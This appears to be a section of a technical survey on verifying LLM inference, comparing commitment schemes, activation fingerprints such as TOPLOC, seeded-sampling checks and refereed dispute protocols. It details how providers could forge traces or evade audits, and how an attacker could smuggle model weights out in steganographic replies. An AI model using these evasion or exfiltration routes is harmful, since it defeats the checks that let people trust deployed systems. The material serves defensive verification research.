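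These attacks were all attempts to imitate the genuine activations, but a forger only needs activations that pass the local checks. If the forger changes one neuron's value and computes everything after it correctly, as in the small network, only one step is false. In a layer of N neurons, a random path goes through that neuron with probability 1/N, or about 0.02% for a layer of 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that no test using a single path can guarantee better odds than this, and suggest sampling several paths.

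They call protection against arbitrary outputs and arbitrary traces "full soundness" and leave it as an open problem for language models. They argue that their analysis does extend to it for classifiers with two possible answers, because a cheating provider can only flip the answer. This argument seems hasty, because the provider could still choose the trace freely, and changing one neuron might be enough to flip the answer.

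### Milliseconds instead of minutes

The path test is attractive because it is fast. Anchuri and colleagues measured it on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card and compared it with zkLLM, a system that proves every step of the computation. They ran both on Llama-2-7B, but took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | Path test (Anchuri and colleagues) | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
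| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Time to verify | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of proof | about 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster, though the two systems offer very different guarantees. Part of the speed comes from what goes into the tree. The provider seals 192 tables of activations, six for each block, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers. It hashes each row as a single leaf, which avoids millions of separate hashes. For a matrix multiplication it seals only the input activations, and for simpler operations it seals the result. Once the numbers are in the graphics card's memory, an opening takes 0.007 milliseconds on average.

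The proof is large because checking one neuron requires all the activations that feed into it. One row from each of the 192 tables, at four bytes per number, is about 3.1 megabytes. Compression reduces this to 1.6 megabytes, and the Merkle openings add 0.1. The verifier holds only a commitment to the weights, so the provider must also send the relevant weights, which doubles the total. This is manageable for an occasional audit but would be a lot of data to send with every chatbot reply.

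### A tree made of polynomials

Baser and colleagues replace the Merkle tree with what they call a Terkle tree. A Merkle opening needs one sibling per level when each parent has two children, but 63 per level when each has 64. A Terkle tree instead stores a polynomial commitment at each parent, and a short proof replaces the siblings.

Suppose a parent node has two children, with the value 2 in position 0 and 5 in position 1. The polynomial f(X) = 2 + 3X passes through both. To prove that position 1 holds 5, the prover subtracts 5 from f(X) and divides by X − 1. This gives exactly 3, because 3X − 3 = 3(X − 1). For a false value such as 6, the division leaves a remainder. The verifier can check the equation f(τ) − 5 = 3(τ − 1) at one secret point τ without seeing the polynomial. The check uses a form of encryption that lets people calculate with τ without learning it.

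If τ is 10, both sides of the equation are 27. But anyone who knew τ could make the false value 6 pass the check by giving 26/9 as the result of the division, since 32 − 6 = 26/9 × 9. A Merkle tree has no such secret, but here one party, or several jointly, must generate τ and destroy it before the system can start. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised setup would invalidate the commitments.

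Verkle trees, an earlier design, used polynomials with one variable. Baser and colleagues arrange each parent's children in a grid and use one variable for each dimension, which reduces the computation the polynomials require. In a tree with 64 children per parent and nearly 17 million leaves, checking an opening took 12 milliseconds with their design, compared with 63 milliseconds for a Verkle tree and 17 seconds for a Merkle tree.

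The comparison overstates the polynomial commitments' advantage over the Merkle tree, because giving each parent 64 children makes a Merkle proof larger than it needs to be. With two children per parent, a proof for the same number of leaves would need only 24 sibling hashes, or 768 bytes, and a computer can check those in well under a millisecond. The Merkle tree tested was also the fastest to build. A clearer advantage of the polynomial commitments is that they preserve addition, so a verifier can confirm that one sealed table is the sum of two others by combining their commitments, without opening any of the numbers.

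The method added little time to a whole run. Generating 512 tokens with Llama-2-13B took 10.165 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Sealing the block outputs and preparing the proof added 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, and the verifier needed about 12 milliseconds and no graphics card. The two sides exchanged 880 bytes, not counting the activations opened for the audit. On three newer models, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma4, the provider's overhead was 0.39% to 0.93%. The method also works for Mixtral 8×7B, which sends each token to a few of its eight "expert" sub-networks. The provider commits to the choice of experts too, so the verifier can check whether it substituted a choice that takes less compute.

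### Choosing which layers to check

Baser and colleagues choose which layers to check by scoring each one on its share of the model's weights and on a statistic of its weight matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in particular directions. When a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, errors in that layer tend to change the output more. The verifier uses its limited resources to check the stretch of consecutive layers with the highest total score, and several verifiers can each check a different stretch.

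A provider that knew the scores could cheat in the layers that nobody checks. The verifier therefore chooses layers only after the provider has published the root, using the scores with some probability and choosing at random otherwise. In tests against a provider that knew this policy, purely random selection missed about 20% of the alterations, and 10.6% of all attempts both escaped detection and changed the output. Relying only on the scores reduced the 10.6% to 4.0% but missed every alteration outside the chosen layers. Mixing the two gives every layer some chance of being checked, as long as checking any one layer fits within the verifier's budget.

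The cryptography guarantees only that the provider can't change the sealed numbers. Whether the verifier detects a false computation is a matter of statistics. Suppose the verifier checks a given layer with probability p, a fraction ρ of that layer's numbers are wrong by more than the tolerance, and the verifier samples k of them. Then, leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography,

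probability of acceptance ≤ 1 − p · [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

If p is one half, 1% of the numbers are wrong and the verifier takes 100 samples, the bound is about 68%. The check does not catch errors within the tolerance or in a layer the verifier never selects.

Measured detection rates were much higher than in this example, because the attacks usually disturbed more of the trace. The method detected 96% of attacks in the main test. Baser and colleagues also simulated three ways for a provider to cut costs. They detected 99% of cases in which the provider skipped blocks, 92% in which it used simplified weight matrices, and 90% in which it computed with four-bit numbers while claiming sixteen. The last result is encouraging because tests of the text alone detect quantization poorly. But these attacks weren't designed to evade the audit, as a determined forger's would be.

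### Checking a whole layer at once

A cheat may evade checks of individual numbers by changing very few of them. *CommitLLM*, a protocol for models with public weights, prevents this in the layers it opens by checking entire matrix multiplications. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires's Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems developed it with LambdaClass, a software company.

The method is called Freivalds' check. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations (5, 6) by a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The correct result is (17, 39). Before any audit, the verifier picks secret random numbers, say 2 and 3, multiplies the rows by them and adds the results, which gives (11, 16). During the audit, it computes 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151 from the inputs and 2 × 17 + 3 × 39 = 151 from the claimed result. If the provider had claimed (17, 40), the second sum would be 154 and wouldn't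 match the first.

For a matrix with thousands of rows, this replaces millions of multiplications with a few thousand, and a mistake in any single neuron affects the sum. The random numbers must stay secret, because a provider that knew them could claim (20, 37), which also gives 151.

The verifier prepares these values from the public weights, along with a Merkle root over the weights. The provider then runs the model on its usual hardware and returns a receipt with each answer. The receipt commits the provider to the trace, the prompt, the software settings, the number of tokens and the random numbers used to choose them. It also covers the key-value cache, which stores data about earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have to recompute it. Because the receipt covers the settings and random numbers, the verifier can repeat the choice of each token it audits. This could reveal a changed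 temperature, which a check of the activations alone would miss.

In an audit, the verifier names the tokens and layers it wants to see. For Llama 70B, LambdaClass reports about 1.3 milliseconds of work per token for a routine audit of ten layers and about 10 milliseconds for a full audit of one token, on an ordinary processor. Recording the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%. That figure excludes the work of building the commitment, which LambdaClass measures separately, so the total overhead is higher. The software is still under development.

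Some parts of the check are weaker than others. The matrix multiplications use eight-bit integers, so the verifier can require exact agreement there, as it can for the conversions between number formats. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, uses floating-point arithmetic that chips don't reproduce exactly, so the verifier accepts small differences. On two models with seven and eight billion weights, more than 99.8% of the values agreed to within one step on the eight-bit scale, but the largest differences were eight and nine steps. A routine audit also samples only part of the key-value cache, so its assurance about earlier tokens is statistical. A deep audit opens the whole cache but requires sending much more data.

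### What an opening gives away

Every opening in the path test reveals real activations and weights. Since the proof contains about as many weights as activations, a single audit of Llama-2-7B would reveal nearly 800,000 weights, or roughly 0.01% of the model. Each challenge selects a new path, so a verifier who made tens of thousands of requests could collect much of the network. That doesn't matter for a model anyone can download, but a company whose weights are secret would have good reason to refuse the audits.

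The other two designs avoid sending weights because the verifier already has them. LambdaClass limits its protocol to open-weight models, and Baser and colleagues assume that the verifier has the weights but lacks the hardware to run them. For a secret model, either design would need an auditor whom the company trusts with a copy of the weights. The activations are also sensitive because they depend on the user's prompt. Customers can audit their own conversations without losing privacy, but an outside auditor could learn something about a private conversation from its activations.

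A provider could instead prove that the selected numbers satisfy the formula without revealing them. Anchuri and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof for this, and expect it to be faster than proving the whole computation because a path is much smaller. They haven't built it. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for judging the value of data before buying it, combines similar techniques. The prover publishes Merkle roots for the weights, the inputs and each layer's activations, and the verifier checks openings and proofs that together cover part of the computation.

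## The case for rerunning the model against the record

A spot check can miss a forgery that changes a single neuron, and is more likely to miss it in a wider network. A verifier who has the weights can avoid this by running the whole model again on the same text and comparing the results with the provider's record. The record can then be very small, because the verifier recomputes everything else. Rerunning the model costs much less than the original run.

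### Why checking is cheaper than generating

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the hardware has to read all the weights from memory for every token. If Llama-2-70B writes a 500-token reply to a single user, the hardware reads 140 gigabytes of weights 500 times. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so most of the computing power goes unused.

A verifier already has the whole reply, and the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The verifier can therefore compute all the positions in one parallel pass, reading the weights once. Servers process prompts the same way in a phase called prefill, before generating the reply token by token in a phase called decoding.

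Estimates of the saving vary widely. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decoding, while Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put it at three to ten times. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, report checks up to 100 times faster than generation. One likely reason the estimates differ is that a busy server generates tokens for many users each time it reads the weights, which makes decoding more efficient and leaves the verifier less to save. If prefill is three to five times faster, checking every reply would add 20% to 33% to the computing time needed to generate it, so a verifier will usually check a random selection.

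### Why an ordinary hash is too strict

The simplest record to check a rerun against would be a hash of the activations. The verifier would recompute the activations, hash them and compare the result with the recorded hash.

Rerunning the model works as a check if both sides use the same hardware and software. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a design for reproducible inference, reports a test on two servers with Nvidia H100 chips, identical software and fixed random choices. In 10,000 runs on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, the hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens matched every time. But when the test compared an H100 with an older A100, the logits differed by about one part in ten million, because the two chips round differently. That difference is enough to change the hash, so an honest provider with H100s would fail a check by a verifier with A100s. The design therefore groups verifiers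 by type of chip.

The parallel pass can cause the same problem on a single chip, because it often adds the numbers in a different order than decoding does. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software can make results repeat exactly on fixed hardware. They still expect verifiers to need some tolerance, because real services use several kinds of chip and their own low-level code.

### TOPLOC's tolerant fingerprint

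*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hash with a fingerprint that changes only a little when the activations change a little. The fingerprint covers the last block's output activations, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 per token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider keeps only the 128 of these that are furthest from zero. The provider also makes one fingerprint for the prompt.

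Large activations are the most reliable to compare. A value near zero often results from two nearly equal numbers cancelling, so a tiny rounding error can change it completely. Ong and colleagues compared the exponents of the activations (the power of two that sets a number's rough size) at the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies. Among the 128 largest values, 99.5% of the exponents matched, compared with 91.5% among all 4,096.

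Storing each value with its position would take six bytes, or 768 bytes for the set. TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. In a toy version, the two largest activations are 4, at position 9, and 6, at position 15. The provider works with remainders after division by 7, which turns the positions into 2 and 1. The polynomial f(x) = 5x + 1 fits both points, because f(2) is 11, which leaves a remainder of 4, and f(1) is 6. The provider stores 5, 1 and the divisor 7.

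The verifier reruns the model, finds its own largest activations at positions 9 and 15, and gets 4 and 6 back from the polynomial. If it had found one of them at position 12 instead, it would have computed f(5) = 26, which leaves a remainder of 5. That value is arbitrary and probably wouldn't match the activation at position 12. The provider therefore doesn't have to store the positions, as long as its divisor gives each of them a different remainder.

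The real polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With two more bytes for the divisor, the fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full final activations. For 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens with Llama-3.1-70B, storing fingerprints instead of activations reduces the total from 6.7 terabytes to about 3.3 gigabytes. At roughly eight bytes per token, the fingerprints could easily fit in each reply's log entry.

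### How much difference to allow

A computer stores a number as a mantissa multiplied by a power of two, so 12 is 1.5 × 2³. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, the mantissa can take 128 evenly spaced values, each one step apart. The verifier compares its 128 exponents with the provider's and counts how many differ. Where the exponents agree, it measures how many steps apart the mantissas are. It rejects the run if more than 38 exponents differ, if the mean mantissa difference is above 10 steps, or if the median is above 8.

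Ong and colleagues tested these limits on honest runs and on runs with a changed model or a hidden system prompt. The honest runs covered two types of graphics card, work split across two cards, and three implementations of attention.

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other hardware or software | at most 28 |
| Added a prompt to praise tacos | at least 67 |
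| Added a prompt to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Added a prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Ran a different model | at least 125 |

TOPLOC classified every case correctly, even though a provider that computed in bf16 while claiming 32-bit precision could match every exponent. Such a provider's mantissas were off by at least 27,892 steps on average, above the limit of 256 for 32-bit runs.

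Ong and colleagues chose the limits after studying these same errors, so the perfect score is better evidence that the cases were far apart than that the method is accurate on new ones. The method is weakest at detecting quantization, where they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit runs. They warn that a verifier may be able to distinguish the two reliably only on matching hardware and software. They also expect small changes to a prompt or light retraining to be harder to detect.

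TOPLOC also scored lower in later tests. Karvonen and colleagues say that it misses small deviations such as quantization because it uses the same limits for all models. In the main test by Baser and colleagues, TOPLOC detected 82.59% of attacks and their own method detected 96%. Both groups were promoting alternatives, but their results fit the warning in the original paper.

The problem seems to be the fingerprint and its limits, not rerunning the model. Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations with a random projection, which mixes all of them into a few numbers, and set the limits from honest runs of the model being checked. With only two output tokens, this separated 4-bit copies from honest runs with an AUC above 0.999. An AUC of 1 means that every dishonest sample scored worse than every honest one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their fingerprints were also 25% to 75%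 smaller than those of existing methods with similar accuracy.

### Checking volunteers' computers

TOPLOC had a serious practical test in 2025, when its developer, Prime Intellect, trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, partly on volunteers' computers. These computers used the current version of the model to attempt mathematics and coding problems, and the company's own servers trained the model on the attempts. A volunteer could have saved money by running a cheaper model, which would have put bad data into the training.

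Each volunteer's computer sent fingerprints with its answers, which slowed generation by only about 1%. Trusted servers checked random subsets of the answers, usually within a minute. If a file failed the check, the volunteer lost a deposit and had to leave the network. An ordinary SHA-256 hash was enough to confirm that volunteers had the right weights, because a correct download matches the original file exactly.

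Fingerprints didn't prevent every shortcut. A volunteer could stop an answer early, so the checkers required each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end with a stop token that the model gave a probability above 10%. To keep volunteers from picking easy problems, the software chose each problem based on the computer's address, the training step and the number of files the computer had already submitted.

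Prime Intellect used a second version of TOPLOC for a later project, SYNTHETIC-2. Volunteers contributed more than 1,250 graphics cards to the project in three days. Some of the models were too large for one machine, so the network split each of them across several volunteers' machines.

### Verifiers who skip the work

INTELLECT-2 could rely on trusted checkers because the company that wanted the answers also ran the checks. An open network might have to pay strangers to check. If almost every run is done honestly, a stranger who always reports "correct" without running anything will almost always be right. Economists and cryptographers call this the verifier's dilemma.

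Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, try to make this kind of laziness unprofitable. Their network divides a model into segments of consecutive layers, and a random draw gives each segment one computer to run it and several to verify it. A check then goes as follows:

1. For each token, the computer running a segment builds a Merkle tree over the activations it hands on, and signs the root.
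2. Once the reply is complete, the verifiers receive the recorded inputs to their segment and recompute its outputs in one parallel pass. All segments can do this at the same time.
3. Each verifier publishes a Merkle root of its own results for the last token. Only then does it receive the activations that the first computer recorded.
4. The verifier compares the two sets and commits to a verdict, without revealing it yet, so that nobody can copy it.
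5. A verifiable random function picks positions in the last token's activations. Its output is unpredictable, but comes with a proof that the holder of a secret key computed it correctly.
6. The verifier reveals its verdict and opens its own values at those positions. A program on a blockchain compares them with the recorded values and takes the verifier's deposit if too many disagree.

A verifier that did no work has therefore committed to a Merkle root computed from invented numbers, and cannot change it. Rounding differences are not a problem because the program compares the opened values within a tolerance and does not require the two roots to match.

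A lazy verifier could still pass if the computer it was checking secretly sent it the activations. The random draw makes this collusion harder, but the protocol also assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the overhead of verification is somewhat higher than their stated figure of about 1% of inference. For Qwen2.5-7B, with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, generation took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's pass took 33, or 2.6% as long. The total overhead for the network is higher still, because several verifiers repeat the work. The paper's formula for the ratio of verification to inference, prompt length divided by total length, would give 80% for this request, so the 1% looks more like a rule of thumb than a result. Even so, a few percent per verifier is a small overhead.

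The model was run on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and an Apple M4 to test the comparison across very different hardware. Of the 3,584 activations compared, 1,240 were identical. When the provider used a quantized copy, only 29 matched. With the selected limits, the test detected 99.85% of attacks but rejected 1.9% of honest runs.

That false alarm rate matters when cheating is rare. If one run in 1,000 is dishonest, the test will raise about 19 false alarms for each real one. A rejected computer can therefore appeal once to a larger group of verifiers. In the suggested payment scheme, a computer earns 6 if the network accepts its work, loses 2 if it accepts a rejection, and loses 10 if it appeals and fails. With a probability p of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when

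6p − 10(1 − p) > −2

which means that p must be above one half. If clearly more than half of all verifiers are honest, an honest computer should have better than even odds and a cheating one worse. But this reasoning assumes that the larger group is more likely to get the answer right. If an unusual chip caused the mismatch, a second group might find exactly the same mismatch.

### Text the model processed but didn't write

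Matching activations show that a model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. A provider could have a small model write the reply, run the advertised model over it once, and record the activations. The verifier's rerun would then match the record. Both the fraud and the check take little compute because the advertised model can process the whole reply in one parallel pass. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this fraud, and Karvonen and colleagues describe such fingerprints as proof of "reconstructability" rather than of how the text was generated.

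To detect a smaller model's text, the INTELLECT-2 checkers examined the probability that the large model gave to each token in the answer. When the large model writes the text itself, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0. The check can reveal a crude substitution, but it can't settle whether a particular reply is genuine, because the large model sometimes picks unlikely tokens too.

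At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the verifier can check each choice. At higher temperatures, many replies are possible unless the record fixes the seed, the starting value from which the software generates all its random numbers. Anyone with the seed can generate the same numbers.

Many servers choose tokens with the Gumbel-Max trick. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. In the earlier example, the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1. Suppose the seed gives random numbers of 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3. The totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3, so the software picks the second token. A verifier whose logits are off by 0.01 will still pick the second token. If the provider claims to have drawn the third, that token's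 total is 2.8 below the second's, far more than rounding could explain.

Karvonen and colleagues score each token by this shortfall and average the scores over many tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method separated 4-bit copies from the original with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It doesn't require the provider to store any activations.

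On Llama-3.1-8B, the method also reliably detected a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens. The temperature change was harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the verifier had to accept honest runs from both A100 and H200 chips, because the wider range of honest results hid the small difference.

The provider must not be able to choose the seed after seeing the prompt. Otherwise it could try seeds until the model produced an answer it liked, and the rerun would confirm that answer. The customer could supply the seed, or the software could derive it from values both sides fixed in advance.

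### Looking for stolen weights in the replies

Rinberg and colleagues apply the same check to a different threat. An attacker who controls a company's inference server could hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary replies by slightly changing the wording, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect them. Fixing the seed leaves the attacker very few word choices that an honest run could also have produced.

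In one design, a separate server records every prompt, reply and seed in a tamper-evident, append-only log. An isolated verification server reruns the model on a secret random sample of the logged prompts and estimates how likely an honest run with the same seed was to produce each token in the reply. It flags any token whose estimated likelihood falls below a limit.

An attacker can hide information in mismatches that the verifier tolerates. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a free choice of one token could carry about 17 bits. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much an attacker could send without being flagged. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced this amount to less than 0.5% of the original capacity, with a false alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

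The limit applies only to data hidden in replies. It doesn't stop an attacker who can copy the weights through another connection or walk out with a disk. The design also requires a complete log, and Rinberg and colleagues assume that no reply can leave the data centre unless the log contains the matching prompt.

### The verifier needs the weights

Rerunning works best for open models, because a customer can download the weights from the developer and check a reseller's record against the advertised model without trusting the reseller's claims about its weights. The customer still needs hardware that can run the model, or has to pay someone else to run it, and whoever does the check sees the prompt and the reply.

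If the weights are secret, only a trusted auditor could rerun the model against the record, and the auditor's copy would give thieves another place to steal the model from. The company could instead keep the verification server on its own premises, as in the design by Rinberg and colleagues. That works well for a company guarding against intruders, but a regulator who suspects the company would need a way to know what the server was running.

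## The case for letting two servers dispute the record

A customer without the hardware to rerun a large model can pay a second company to run it. If the two answers match, the customer accepts them. If they differ, at least one company is wrong, and the customer has to find out which without repeating the whole run.

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed how to resolve a dispute between two servers over the result of any computer program, and built a prototype for ordinary Windows software. The customer acts as referee, finding the first step on which the servers disagree and checking only that step. They call this refereed delegation in the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013).

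Letting servers dispute the record requires only one of them to be honest. A referee reaches the right answer even if all the other servers collude, whereas two colluding servers would win a majority vote among three. In *VerSum*, van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014) used the idea to let small devices query the whole history of Bitcoin transactions. They point out that customers would only hire companies they believed to be honest. The risk is that someone hacks or coerces one of these companies, and doing that to all of them at once is harder.

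### Finding the first disagreement

Each server builds a Merkle tree over its execution trace and sends the root to the referee. Take the toy hash again, and suppose that server A's trace is the earlier list of eight numbers, with the root 66. Server B made a mistake in the sixth step, which also changed the two steps after it:

```
root                  55
              06              05
          69      71      52      21
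leaves  85  16  50  17  18  28  36  73
data    12  45  07  88  31  61  05  96
```

Suppose the sixth step should take the fourth number and subtract four times the third. The referee has only the two roots, 66 and 55, and proceeds as follows:

1. Each server sends the two values under its root. A sends 06 and 78, and B sends 06 and 05. The referee hashes each pair to confirm that it gives that server's root. The left values match, so the servers agree on the first four numbers, and the referee continues in the right half.
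2. A sends 03 and 81, the values under its 78. B sends 52 and 21, the values under its 05. Both positions differ, and the referee follows the left one because it covers earlier steps.
3. A sends 18 and 21, and B sends 18 and 28. The left values match, so the first disagreement is the sixth number.
4. The servers reveal their sixth numbers, 60 and 61. One of them also opens the third and fourth numbers, 7 and 88. With the sibling 69, these hash to 06, which both servers have already accepted. The referee computes 88 − 4 × 7 = 60 and rejects B's answer.

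The referee has to find the first disagreement. A step's inputs always come earlier in the trace, so at that point both servers have committed to the same inputs, and only one result can be right. At a later disagreement, such as the eighth number, B might have done the arithmetic correctly on false inputs.

Each round halves the part of the trace in dispute, so a trace of about a million steps (2^20) takes 20 rounds, and a trace of a billion steps would take 30. A server sends two 32-byte hashes per round, or 1,280 bytes over 20 rounds.

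For the last check, the referee must already have the prompt, a commitment to the weights, and a plan of the network showing which activations and weights each step uses. The servers send the rest. If the disputed step is a neuron with 4,096 inputs, that means 4,096 activations and 4,096 weights, about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number, plus the openings needed to check them against the commitments. The referee doesn't need the full model or a graphics card.

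If the other server is honest, the search is certain to find a single altered neuron in a wide layer, which a random path test will probably miss.

### Two servers running a neural network

Anchuri and colleagues adapted the search to neural networks. They order the neurons so that each one comes after the neurons that feed into it. Each server commits to a list with one entry per neuron, and each entry contains that neuron's activation and a hash of all the activations before it. The referee compares the entries at the midpoint and continues with whichever half contains the first disagreement.

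The extra hash is necessary because two traces can diverge before the midpoint and still have the same activation there. For example, both activations may be exactly zero, as many are. Without the hash, the referee might conclude that everything up to the midpoint matched and search the wrong half.

Once the search has isolated one neuron, the servers open the activations and weights that feed into it, and the referee applies the usual formula to them. If a server's record of the input doesn't match the prompt, the referee rejects that server immediately. Anchuri and colleagues sketch a proof that the protocol always accepts the correct answer if at least one server is honest and the commitment to the weights is genuine.

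They don't report how long a dispute takes. Sealing the trace would probably take longer than the few milliseconds it took in their path test, because the dispute protocol needs one entry per activation instead of one per row.

The proof also assumes that honest servers always compute identical numbers, so they need the same random seed. If they use different chips, the search will lead the referee to a harmless discrepancy in the last digit, and the referee's own result might match neither server's.

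### Making different chips agree

Chips get different results mostly because they add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, introduced a way for a second machine to match the first by following a log of the first machine's rounding decisions. They wanted an auditor to be able to repeat a model's training exactly, but suggest that the method could also work for generating text. Both machines calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each operation. Results from different chips differ only in the last digits,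 so this rounding removes most of the differences.

Rounding can still give two machines different results when a value lies close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. If the first machine gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The first machine therefore logs that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. For values far from the switching point, the first machine logs that the auditor should ignore its choice. Otherwise the auditor could introduce an error. If the first machine rounded 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor with 1.9999 would also round down and get 1.

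With this log, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models in every pairing, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per training step, but the auditor needed only around 20 of its entries. A dishonest trainer could falsify log entries, but only to choose among results that honest rounding might have produced.

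*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by using RepOps, a software library that adds the terms of each sum in the same order on every chip. The chip can still compute thousands of sums in parallel, because they don't affect one another. Most of the paper's authors work at Gensyn, a company that wants to pool computing power from machines it doesn't control.

With RepOps, inference on an A100 took 98% longer for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% longer for a version with one billion weights. On the T4, an older and smaller chip, the smaller model took 218% longer. Running the larger model on two servers with A100s would therefore use about four times the computing time of one ordinary run. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and a single graphics card, while commercial services often use fewer bits and split large models across several cards.

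Verde is the dispute protocol that runs on top of this library. It first narrows the disagreement to one step of training or inference, and then to one operator, such as a matrix multiplication. For each operator, a server records the type of operation, where its inputs came from, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. There are few enough operators that each server can send the whole list of hashes at once. What the referee does next depends on how the two records of the first disputed operator differ:

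- If the servers disagree about the operation or its place in the network, the referee consults the published plan of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee asks for an opening that shows where it came from, either the committed weights or the output of an earlier operator that both servers accepted.
- If they disagree about the output, the referee recomputes the operator.

Only the last case requires real computation, and Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. With more than two servers, the referee can repeat the procedure as a tournament, but the winner will be dishonest if all the servers are.

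### Accepting an answer unless someone objects

Running every prompt twice is wasteful if most providers are honest. In an optimistic scheme, one server runs the model, and its answer stands unless someone challenges it before a deadline. The idea comes from blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Calculations on a blockchain are expensive, so users do the work elsewhere and post only the result.

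A blockchain can't tell from a challenge alone whether the answer or the accusation is false, as *Game of Coding* (2026) points out, so it needs the search for the first disagreement to settle the dispute. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), the search goes through the model's layers first, then through the matrix multiplications inside the disputed layer. The challenger has to put down a deposit, which discourages frivolous claims.

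*EigenAI* uses a deadline but no search. Before the deadline, anyone can ask a few randomly chosen computers to rerun the request, and the result carries no penalty. Anyone can also file a formal challenge, in which a larger committee reruns the request and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. If the provider loses, it can forfeit its deposit. This is simpler than a search, but every committee member has to run the whole model.

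The main objection to optimistic schemes is the wait. *Fortytwo* (2025), which proposes a rival scheme, gives seven days as the usual challenge period for opML, an early optimistic system for machine learning, and calls this too long for most applications. That seems right when an answer triggers something irreversible, such as a payment. The wait matters less for a chatbot, because the user can read the answer at once and only the provider's payment is delayed. Shortening the deadline risks leaving challengers too little time to rerun the model and object.

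Until the deadline, the provider must also store its trace or be able to recreate it exactly. For training, Arun and colleagues suggest storing a limited number of checkpoints and recomputing the parts between them if there is a dispute. With 20 checkpoints, a server would have to repeat less than 6% of the training, and the checkpoints for a model with eight billion weights would take up a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints, it would repeat about 1% but need a few terabytes.

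### Disputes that allow for rounding

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, let providers use ordinary chips and software, and treat two results as equal if they are close enough. A dispute works like this:

1. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots for the weights and the list of operators, along with the difference allowed for each operator.
2. A provider runs the model and publishes a hash that covers the prompt, the output, the model, the hardware and the deadline. It also puts down a deposit.
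3. A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the limit.
4. The provider divides the operators into consecutive groups and commits to the inputs and outputs of each group. The challenger recomputes them and names the first group whose output is too far off. They repeat this within that group until one operator remains. Anyone who misses a time limit loses.
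5. The challenger can demand a proof that the last operator's output is within the largest rounding error that the arithmetic allows. If the output is within that bound but still looks wrong, a committee reruns the operator and votes, using the stricter published limit.

Yao and colleagues set the published limits by running each model on four types of Nvidia chip, recording the largest differences between the results, and multiplying these by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. They then tried to change a model's prediction by altering activations within each set of limits. Up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded under the worst-case bounds they chose for the protocol. None succeeded under the published limits.

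The committee therefore helps protect against a careful cheat, but only if most of its members are honest, an assumption that refereed delegation was designed to avoid. A crude substitution, such as a different model, should usually fail the worst-case check, so catching it wouldn't require a committee.

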